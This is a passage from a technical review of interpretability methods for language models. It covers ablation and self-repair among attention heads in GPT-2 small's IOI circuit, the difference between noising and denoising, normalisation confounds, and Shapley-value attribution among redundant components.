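4. Once q is 0, the bracket equals b. Ablating the first candidate now removes w, while ablating the second still changes nothing.

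When q and b are 0 or 1, the bracketed expression equals q OR b, and b has the same value with or without the primary set. The "dormant backup" in the proof is therefore more like a member of the duplicate pair than a component that switches on. The same argument works for the main-and-backup network when x is yes, if the irrelevant candidate also outputs zero.

The proof covers only scores computed from one component at a time. It does not settle whether comparing components in the intact network could reveal a backup.

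### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small by removing the three name mover heads and checking how highly the method ranked the eight documented backups. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Score used to rank the heads | AUC |
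|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head alone | 0.603 |
| Best single-component score from the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' output size, intact network | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name, intact network | 0.96 |
| Change in direct effect after removing the name movers | 0.971 |

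The subtraction matters because many heads have large effects whether or not the name movers are present. The choice of heads to remove also matters. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, size of effect on the logits and depth. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40.

Two scores computed from the intact network found the backups about as well as conditional co-ablation did, though one requires knowing which heads are the name movers and the other requires knowing what they do. The documented list may also favour methods like conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues chose its eight heads by their effects after the same knockout. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list of five likely backups using only the intact network. Conditional co-ablation recovered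 these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. However, only four of the eight heads it ranked highest are documented backups.

The damage from joint removal shows how much the name movers and backups cover for each other. The intact logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Damage from joint removal | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.28 | 0.30 |
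| Eight backups | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All eleven | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Treating each group as one component gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. Neither group looks very important while the other is present. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remains, so other components must also support the right answer.

The name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the logit difference in the intact network and nothing after their removal. The backups' direct contribution then rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39. Heads outside the documented list therefore compensate by about 1.2, slightly more than the backups' 1.1. Some of that 1.2 probably comes from the negative name movers.

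Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from other families, ranging from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. No list of backups exists for these models, so the team instead gave each model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, a task that relies on induction heads. They removed the four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. In every model, this did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as removing the same four induction heads and ten random heads.

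This is weaker evidence than the IOI result. Removing the next ten induction heads did more damage in three of the eight models. On average, conditional co-ablation did slightly worse than the single-component score that reached only 0.665 on the IOI backups. A method can also do well on this test by choosing any heads whose removal is harmful, whether or not they are backups.

### The freezing test

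A component can matter more after another is ablated even if its own output doesn't change. An experimenter can test whether B responds to the loss of A by ablating A while freezing B, which means holding B's output at the value it had in the intact network. The table gives the accuracy of three of the example networks, with the outputs of ablated components set to zero.

| Network | A ablated | A ablated, B frozen | A and B ablated |
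|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Main and backup | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worker and idle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Freezing B at its intact output does no harm in the duplicate pair, because that output was already correct. It breaks the main-and-backup network, because B's intact output was zero and B can no longer switch on. The test therefore distinguishes two networks that give identical results under single and joint zero ablation.

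In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze the eight documented backups, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the backups instead lowered it by a further 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28). So a little over half of what the backups contribute after the knockout seems to come from their response to it, and they were already contributing the rest. By this estimate, they are partly backups and partly duplicates. The comparison is rough, since later components may respond differently to frozen outputs and to zeros.

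Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest caused a loss of 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. But freezing the top eight heads from the best single-component score caused a loss of 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup. A large loss from freezing shows that the heads' response supports the behaviour, but they may be responding by opposing the right answer less.

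### Taking over or opposing less

Rushing and Nanda describe a simple case of reduced opposition. Component A adds 1 to a logit, and B reads A's output and subtracts 0.7, leaving 0.3. If A is ablated, B subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The self-repair is 0.7, even though B cannot perform A's function.

The next table compares counterweights with the other relations, using the output when x is yes as the score. A negative effect means removing B raises the score.

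| B's relation to A | Effect of removing B, A present | Effect of removing B, A absent | Growth in squared effect | Loss from freezing B, A absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Counterweight | −0.7 | 0 | −0.49 | 0.7 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction between A and the counterweight is 0 − (−0.7) = +0.7, the same sign as for a substitute. Conditional co-ablation avoids this confusion because it compares the sizes of effects, and a counterweight's effect shrinks when A is gone. The freezing test alone would misclassify a counterweight as a backup. Together, the two tests distinguish all four relations.

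Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally the release of counterweights, meaning later components that were already opposing the removed signal. They asked four chat models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They then moved these neurons' values in steps from normal, through a neutral midpoint, to the values for the opposite verdict. Most later components' contributions changed along a straight line, whereas components that switched on only after losing the signal would have stayed flat at first and then risen. Of the 81 later neurons and other directions tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved against the signal. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven moved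 against the signal.

A straight line shows a gradual response, but it doesn't rule out a backup. A component whose contribution rises linearly from 0 at full signal to 1 at no signal would meet Ahmad and colleagues' definition of a counterweight, even though it takes over the lost work. The documented IOI backups seem closer to this case, since their combined direct contribution is positive in the intact network and grows after the knockout. The counterweight account fits the negative name movers better.

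Both kinds of response can occur in the same network. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the ten strongest name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair on IOI prompts. Heads that normally suppress the right name contributed 0.32 logits by suppressing it less. The net response of all other heads and MLP blocks contributed 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for the final normalisation step.

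Repair was weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models trained on the same data, ablating enough heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered all of it and slightly more. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost 0.38. It had much less suppression to release (0.2 logits, compared with 1.1), and its other heads also responded less. The OPT model family showed the same trend. If the trend continues in today's much larger models, results from GPT-2 small will overstate their self-repair.

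Some apparent repair may come from cancellation that also happens in undamaged networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families, without any ablation. When an earlier layer writes less, the next layer has less to reverse, which can look like repair. But this pattern can't explain the original IOI result, because GPT-2 is one of the two families that lack it.

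### Normalisation as a rival explanation

A logit can also recover without a response from any head or MLP block. Before turning the final residual stream into logits, a transformer divides it by a normalisation factor that grows with the vector's length. Ablating a head often shortens the vector, so the factor falls from S to a smaller value S′, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. If nothing else responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

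change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rescaling offsets 0.19 of the drop, although no component has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the 2% of tokens where that effect is largest. Because some tokens gave extreme values, they capped each token's share between 0 and 100%, so the average could partly reflect full repair on some tokens and none on others. The replacement value also matters. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, resampling reduced the normalisation factor on 91% of these tokens, compared with all of them under zero ablation.

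Rescaling should matter less when the score is a logit difference, because it multiplies the gap between two logits, which is often much smaller than the logits themselves. Multiplying a logit difference of 2.57 by 1.02 adds only about 0.05. Experiments that control for rescaling support this. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors at their intact values, the AUC for the IOI backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. Normalisation therefore seriously confounds measurements of a single logit, but it doesn't account for the IOI backups.

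### The need to know the primary set

Conditional co-ablation finds backups only for a primary set that the experimenter already knows. The set can be incomplete, since removing just one of the three name movers still gave an AUC of 0.94. Including the wrong heads lowers the AUC more than leaving out right ones. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced it to 0.74, and using the S-inhibition heads instead of the name movers reduced it to 0.69.

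Testing every set of components is impractical even in a small model. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, and testing them all would take about 69 million forward passes over the prompts, even if the experimenter measured each head's effect in the intact network only once.

Removing components one at a time is a poor way to find the primary set, because a good backup hides the importance of the component it replaces. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for direct effects on the logits, which self-repair cannot hide. But an early component may have no direct effect, because it affects the output only through later components. If it also has a good backup, both components could go unnoticed.

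## Does restoring a component give the same answer as removing it?

Every test so far starts with a working network and removes part of it. An experimenter can also start with a failing network and restore one component's normal output. If a component has a good backup, removing it does little damage, but restoring it when nothing else works may recover the right answer. The two experiments can therefore rank the same components very differently.

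### Four runs of the network

Both experiments use a clean input, which the network handles correctly, and a corrupted input that differs in the relevant fact. In the IOI task, the corrupted sentence often names three unrelated people. For a component M, let Y(r, m) be the network's score, where r is the input the rest of the network receives and m is the input that M's output comes from. Each of r and m is 1 for the clean input and 0 for the corrupted input.

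| Run | Rest of the network | Output of M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | Y(1, 1) |
| Noising | clean | corrupted | Y(1, 0) |
| Denoising | corrupted | clean | Y(0, 1) |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | Y(0, 0) |

The noising effect is Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0), the damage from corrupting M alone. The denoising effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0), the gain from restoring M alone. In both experiments, later components respond to M's new output.

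Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, connect these effects to causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the routes it takes. Noising measures M's natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures its pure indirect effect (PIE). Both are "indirect" because they concern the part of the input's influence that passes through M. The effect is "pure" when everything that bypasses M keeps its corrupted value. (Judea Pearl's 2001 definition uses "natural" for the effect that is "pure" here, so other work may reverse the labels.) The two effects differ by an interaction between M and the rest of the network:

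NIE = PIE + INT, where INT = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0).

This resembles the interaction between two components, with the rest of the network as the second component, but has the opposite sign. Components that compensate for each other have a positive pair interaction and a negative INT.

### The example networks

Let the clean input be yes, the corrupted input be no, and the score be 1 if the network answers yes.

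| Network | Component | Noising | Denoising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair | A or B | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Main and backup | A | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Main and backup | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine voters | Any voter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND pair | A or B | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Chain (A copies x, B copies A) | A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Corrupting one duplicate does nothing because the other still outputs yes. Restoring one is enough because the output needs only one yes.

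In the main-and-backup network, denoising finds A but not B. Because A is on in the clean run, B's output there is zero, and putting that output into the corrupted run restores nothing. To find a backup that is inactive in the clean run, an experimenter still has to remove the main component first, as conditional co-ablation does.

With the nine voters, corrupting one vote lowers the total to 16 and restoring one vote raises it to 2, so neither changes the final answer. If the score is the total instead, corrupting or restoring any one vote changes it by 2. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores partly for this reason. They add that a yes-or-no score can also give all the credit to the one contributor that happens to push the result past the threshold.

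Denoising also distinguishes the AND pair from the chain, which joint ablation could not do. Restoring A alone is enough in the chain, because B then copies it, but it is not enough in the AND pair.

### Reading the results as AND and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda interpret the difference between noising and denoising using logic gates. Noising finds every member of an AND gate, since losing any one member breaks the gate, and denoising finds every member of an OR gate. They suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, although a fully dormant backup like B does not behave as one under denoising.

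Their example of an AND gate is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising shows that the network needs the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean output already contains the result of the earlier steps. A component that restores the behaviour on its own may therefore depend on many others.

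In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this reading to sort edges, the connections between components. They searched for important edges once with noising and once with denoising. They labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did, which suggests that its contribution simply adds to the others. In GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the OR edges into a component came almost exclusively from heads of the same class in the published circuit, while the AND edges typically came from different classes. This pattern would be expected if heads of the same class can substitute for one another.

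They also removed one or two edges from each gate and found that losing a single OR edge had little effect. This is weak confirmation, because an edge is labeled OR only if noising failed to pick it out. The proportions of the three types are also a poor measure of how redundant the network is, because they depend on the search method. A greedy search found about equal numbers of each, while a search with learned masks found far more ADDER edges. With the nine voters, for example, the final answer flips only when a fifth vote changes, so a greedy search in either direction would discard the first four voters it tests and keep the other five, although all nine do the same job.

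### When noising and denoising agree

Suppose M contributes *m* on the clean input, everything that bypasses it contributes *b*, both contribute zero on the corrupted input, and the score is the square of their sum. Then

INT = (m + b)² − b² − m² + 0 = 2mb.

The interaction is large only if both contributions change a lot between the two inputs. If the score were the sum itself, INT would be zero. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version for smooth networks:

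INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in M's output and in the bypassing signal, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream. INT vanishes if M's output or the bypassing signal is the same on both inputs. It also vanishes if their effects on the score add, as they do when all later computation is affine (linear plus a constant) over the relevant range.

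Transformers compiled from programs often meet this last condition. INT was effectively zero throughout 99 of 129 such transformers in a collection built to test interpretability methods. A method can therefore do well on much of this collection without accounting for interactions between a component and the rest of the network.

In trained models, noising and denoising can disagree widely. The table gives the rank correlation between heads' average noising and denoising effects.

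| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
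| Greater-Than | The starting year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the high correlations to the similarity of the clean and corrupted prompts. Symmetry may also explain part of them. When the corruption swaps two names, the corrupted sentence is also an ordinary IOI sentence, with the other name as its answer. Noising a head on this pair is therefore the same run as denoising it with the pair reversed. If both orders are equally common, noising and denoising must have the same average effect, however strongly the components interact. In the duplicate pair, for example, INT is −1 when the clean input is yes and +1 when it is no, so the average is zero.

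The low correlations also need careful interpretation, because a rank correlation gives every head equal weight, including heads with effects so close to zero that their order means little, and larger models have more heads. But the disagreement extends to important heads.

### The IOI heads that each ranking misses

The next table gives average effects on the logit difference over 1,000 pairs of sentences. The corrupted sentence in each pair has three unrelated names. The ranks are out of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

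| Head | Class | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 3 | 0.378 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 4 | 0.113 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | 12 | −0.024 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 |
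| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 |

Head 9.9 has by far the largest denoising effect, but its noising effect is only about a ninth as large. Corrupting head 9.6, one of the three main name-copying heads, improves the score, so ranking heads by noising effect places it among the most harmful in the model.

In the clean run, other heads still promote "Mary" and later heads can compensate for the loss of 9.9. In the corrupted run, little else promotes "Mary". The negative name movers probably also suppress it less, because "Mary" is not in the corrupted sentence for them to attend to. The "pure" effect may therefore overstate what 9.9 contributes in normal use, while the noising effect understates it.

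Denoising misses the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only head 5.5 does by denoising. These heads help determine which name the name movers copy. The corrupted sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so changing which name the name movers copy hardly affects the difference between those two logits. The corrupted sentence also has no repeated name for the rest of the mechanism to process.

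The choice of corrupted sentence can also cause noising to miss these heads. When the corrupted sentence swaps the two names, the repeated name keeps its position, and noising leaves all four induction heads, including 5.5, out of the top 26. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the names also causes a problem for denoising. The corrupted run favours the wrong name, so a patch that merely disrupts the model moves the logit difference towards zero and can look like a partial recovery.

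### Two kinds of backup

The four backups that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising effect, but between 15th and 128th by noising effect. A natural explanation is that the name movers compensate when a backup is noised. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by noising all three name movers and remeasuring each backup's noising effect.

| Backup head | Behaviour | Effect with name movers intact | Change after noising them |
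|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | Favours the first "John" | −0.359 | +0.596 |

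Three of the four heads that resemble name movers matter about as much with the name movers as without them. By this measure, they are weak contributors that work alongside the name movers, not backups that replace them. Without the name movers, the effect of head 10.2 grows sixfold, and head 11.2 switches from harming the score to helping it. The eight changes add up to 1.06, and more than half of that comes from head 11.2.

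This result need not contradict the large rise in the backups' direct contributions that Gong and colleagues found after removing the name movers, because the two experiments measure different things. A head can write more strongly in favour of "Mary" without its total effect growing if later heads offset the increase.

INT doesn't predict which backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers. It is clearly negative for 10.10 (−0.37), which doesn't respond, and close to zero for 11.2, which responds most. A negative INT shows that a head overlaps with something in the rest of the network, but it doesn't identify what the head overlaps with.

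### One sign, several relations

Vaidyanathan and colleagues make a similar objection to the AND/OR reading, because different relations can give INT the same sign. INT is positive for the induction heads, which fit the AND reading because they help only when later heads can use their signal. It is also positive for the negative name movers, which harm the score.

Interactions between pairs of heads separate these cases, but their signs can also be misleading. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative interaction, as expected when one head depends on another's output. A positive interaction normally indicates substitutes, where one head helps more when the other is corrupted. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover have a positive interaction, but they are not substitutes. Their interaction is positive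 because the negative name mover does less harm when the S-inhibition head is corrupted. For example, corrupting S-inhibition head 8.6 moves the noising effect of negative name mover 10.7 from −1.25 to −0.62.

The MLP blocks that GPT-2 small uses for the Greater-Than task are a clearer case of overlap. Ablating MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Both blocks help when intact, and each matters more when the other is missing. Earlier work had described most of the early blocks as a chain, in which ablating a pair should lower the score by less than the sum of the separate drops.

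### Removing all heads does less damage than removing the circuit

Noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 3.68, but noising only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers it by 4.75. Noising all the heads did less damage than noising only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, so a few outliers cannot explain the difference.

The figure of 3.68 is probably close to the whole logit difference. Only attention heads move information between positions, so once all of them carry corrupted outputs, the final position is in the same state as in the corrupted run. The prompt in that run contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference should be near zero. Noising only the circuit therefore pushes the logit difference past zero, to about 1.07 in favor of "John".

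The other 118 heads cause this preference. Noising them while the circuit is intact lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Noising them after the circuit has been noised raises the difference by about 1.07, so they had been favouring the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is about −2.5.

This makes it hard to say what share of the behaviour the circuit causes. Removing the circuit's 26 heads does 129% as much damage as removing every head. Keeping only those 26 heads preserves 2.24 of the 3.68, or 61%. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% comes from a different ablation method. Neither 129% nor 61% is the circuit's true share.

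### Patching against ablation

Noising and denoising insert replacement values into runs on different inputs. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares two interventions on the same input. Patching replaces a component's output with its output on a second input, and ablation removes the component's contribution. In Khemais's simplified model, each component adds a number to a score whose sign determines the answer. Patching changes the score by the difference between the component's contributions on the two inputs. Ablation changes it by the size of the contribution on the current input, so either change can be large when the other is small.

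Suppose two components each contribute 1 when x is yes and −0.5 when x is no, and the network answers yes if their sum is positive. When x is no, the sum is −1. Patching one component with its output for yes raises the sum to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating it by setting its output to zero raises the sum only to −0.5, so the answer stays no. Each component therefore seems to control the answer when patched but not to matter when ablated. This disagreement doesn't require self-repair, since neither component's output depends on the other's.

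Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small trained transformer. The network had to look up the value paired with a key, and a marker indicated whether the prompt showed the key itself or a scrambled version. Patching the first MLP block's output between the two prompt formats flipped the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating the same block's contribution left 57% of answers correct. The patching test used only 20 pairs of inputs, and the ablation removed only the main directions in which the block's output differed between formats, so some of the signal may have survived. Guo and colleagues found a related gap between swapping and zeroing in GPT-2 small, which suggests that the problem extends beyond toy networks.

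The set of heads that looks most important can also depend on which test is used. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) varied the number of Bs and Cs in prompts to Pythia-410M and measured the shift in its preference between two answer words. They gave sets of heads a removal score for how much of the shift disappeared under ablation, and a recovery score for how closely patching reproduced it, with 1 as a perfect score on each. When the Bs came first, one head scored 0.91 for removal and 0.97 for recovery. When the Cs came first, the twelve heads they chose using both tests scored 0.66 and 0.76. Another set of twelve, chosen by sensitivity, scored higher on removal (0.70) but lower on recovery (0.65). These figures come from one fixed prompt for each count and order, so they don't show how much the trade-off varies between prompts.

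"Restoring" can also mean undoing an ablation within the same prompt, which is a weaker test than denoising. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, zeroed a head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Restoring the head's normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%. Restoring it everywhere would repair all of the damage by definition, so this result shows where the head's output matters, not whether the head is sufficient for the task. Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition question to a subtraction question. The log-probability of the addition question's answer rose by 1.21, but a control that moved the output between two questions with the same operation produced a rise of 1.34. The head's output evidently carried some information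 about the source question, but not specifically the instruction to add.

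## How can responsibility be divided among overlapping components?

Ablating duplicate components one at a time makes each look useless, while restoring them one at a time makes each look sufficient. An experimenter can instead test a component with many different sets of other components ablated, then either average its effects or search for the set that makes its effect largest. Averaging gives every component a share of the credit, but two components can receive equal shares both when either is enough on its own and when both are needed.

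### The Shapley value

In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. To apply it to a network, remove the *n* components one at a time in random order until all are ablated, and credit each component with the extra damage that its removal does. The Shapley value is the average credit over all *n*! orders:

φ(i) = average over orders of [E(S ∪ {i}) − E(S)],

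where S is the set of components removed before i.

In the nine-voter example, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. When x is yes and each removed voter's output is replaced with zero, which counts as a vote for no, the network fails at the fifth removal. The voter removed fifth therefore gets all the credit for that order. Each voter is fifth in a ninth of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/9, although removing it alone doesn't change the score.

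Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, list four properties that only this rule has:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the damage from removing everything.
- Symmetry: components that make the same difference to every set receive equal values.
- Dummy: a component that never makes a difference receives zero.
- Linearity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs.

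The Shapley value cannot distinguish a pair of duplicates from a pair that the network needs together. With only two components, it averages the damage from removing a component first and the damage from removing it second. These are 0 and 1 for a duplicate, and 1 and 0 for a member of the AND pair, so every component gets 1/2. Any other rule with the first two properties gives the same result, because it must divide the whole damage and treat interchangeable components equally.

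The value of 1/9 also does not show how many voters the network can lose. If the replacement value is the mean, each removed voter abstains and the network fails only at the ninth removal. Each voter is last in a ninth of the orders, so its Shapley value is again 1/9, even though the network can now lose eight voters instead of four.

### Sampling and cost

An exact calculation requires measuring the damage from removing each subset of components. The nine voters have 512 subsets, but the number doubles with each additional component, so experimenters usually average over a sample of random orders. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) used a method called multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to do this for Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight experts each. It sampled 1,000 random orders of the 256 experts, which involved up to 255,000 different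 ablated networks and took just under nine days on one GPU.

Even so, estimates of small values can be noisy. In the voter example, each order gives a voter a credit of 0 or 1, so an estimate of its value of 0.111 from 1,000 orders has a standard error of about 0.010. If 256 components voted in the same way, each would have a value of 0.0039, with a standard error of 0.0020. Scores that change more gradually, such as accuracy over many questions, should give less noisy estimates.

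Dixit and colleagues ranked the experts by their Shapley values on simple arithmetic, then removed them while the model solved school mathematics problems. The intact model got about 65% right. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered the score by 14 percentage points, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. The researchers suggest that redundancy among the low-ranked experts may explain the model's resilience to their removal. An expert can have a low value because it contributes little, or because many others can perform the same important function and each receives a small share of the credit. If the 70 experts had been substitutes only for one another, removing them all should have lowered the score much more. Most of them probably contributed little to this task or had substitutes among the remaining experts.

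The method gives a clearer result in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Dixit and colleagues trained networks with 200 hidden neurons, some with a penalty on large weights (regularisation) and some without. In the penalised networks, removing the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 did no harm. Without the penalty, accuracy was still 50% after the top 40 were removed, so the penalty had made the networks depend on fewer neurons.

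Dixit and colleagues summarise such differences with an index of distributed computation. It squares each neuron's value, divides by the sum of the squares and computes the entropy of the resulting shares, scaled so that equal shares give 1. The nine voters, the duplicate pair and the AND pair all score 1, so the index measures how evenly credit is spread, not how many components the network can lose and still work. They acknowledge that one cannot tell from individual contributions whether two neurons overlap, and recommend analysing pairs as well.

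### Interactions of every order

The interaction between two components extends to larger sets. For three components it is

I(A, B, C) = E({A, B, C}) − E({A, B}) − E({A, C}) − E({B, C}) + E({A}) + E({B}) + E({C}),

which is the part of the joint damage that the single effects and pair interactions don't explain. The general formula, known as the Möbius decomposition, is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |W|) · E(W), summed over all subsets W of T.

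The damage from any set is then the sum of the interaction terms of all its non-empty subsets. The interaction term of a single component is its single effect.

The Shapley value divides each term equally among its members. Each duplicate therefore gets its single effect of 0 plus half of the pair interaction of +1, and each member of the AND pair gets its single effect of 1 plus half of the pair interaction of −1. Both totals are 1/2, so the Shapley value doesn't distinguish the two networks, although the separate terms do. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) applies the same formula to the entropy of heads' outputs instead of ablation damage.

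For the nine voters with zero as the replacement value, the terms are as follows.

| Number of voters in the set | Number of such sets | Interaction term of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 126 | 1 | 126 |
| 6 | 84 | −5 | −420 |
| 7 | 36 | 15 | 540 |
| 8 | 9 | −35 | −315 |
| 9 | 1 | 70 | 70 |

The totals add up to 1, which is the damage from removing all the voters. Every term below order five is zero because removing four or fewer voters can't change the answer, so a search over all 36 pairs, or even all 126 sets of four, finds nothing. The large numbers further down are corrections for double counting. A set of six voters contains six sets of five, each with a term of 1, but removing all six causes damage of only 1, so the six-way term has to be 1 − 6 = −5. The −5 doesn't indicate a separate mechanism that needs six voters.

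Bouchaffra drops all terms involving more than two components to make the calculation feasible. The same approximation, applied to ablation damage in the vote, would give every voter a value of zero.

Faster searches also depend on assumptions about the terms. *SPEX* (2025) describes a method that can handle more than 1,000 features but may fail unless only a few interactions matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) reduces the computation further by using a pattern common in language models, where large sets that interact tend to contain smaller sets that also interact. This helped to find interactions between attention heads on a question-answering task, and allowed more heads to be pruned than scores for separate heads did. The voters fit neither assumption if interactions are Möbius terms, since 256 of the 511 terms are non-zero and each of those involves at least five voters.

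A pair test can still succeed if the experimenter first removes other voters. If three are removed, six remain. Losing either member of a pair then does no harm, but losing both leaves four votes and breaks the network, so the interaction is +1 and the two voters are substitutes. If four are removed, five remain and losing any one breaks the network, so the interaction is −1 and the same two voters are both necessary.

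### Shapley interaction indices

Interaction indices average the interaction between two components over different sets of other components that have already been removed, much as the Shapley value averages a single component's effect. The two best-known indices weight these sets differently.

The Shapley interaction index treats a pair as one item in the random order. With nine voters, the number of others removed before the pair is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 7. The pair's interaction is +1 after three removals and −1 after four. Each case has a weight of 1/8, so the two cancel and the index is zero for every pair.

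The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the two components separate and counts only the voters removed before either of them. The probability that three voters are removed first is 10/72, and the probability for four is 8/72, so the index is the difference, 2/72, or 1/36. The indices of the 36 pairs add up to 1, the whole damage. Dhamdhere and colleagues, who proposed the index, derived the same result for majority votes of any size and regard it as an advantage. They argue that a majority vote is all about interaction, so a score of zero for every pair is misleading.

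Zero is misleading, but 1/36 is not easy to interpret either, because it divides an effect that needs five voters among pairs that cannot produce it. Dhamdhere and colleagues also start with everything ablated and add components, whereas the calculation above starts with the intact network and removes them. The voters score +1/36 both ways, but a positive score indicates substitutes when components are removed and partners when they are added, so the same sign has opposite meanings for the same network.

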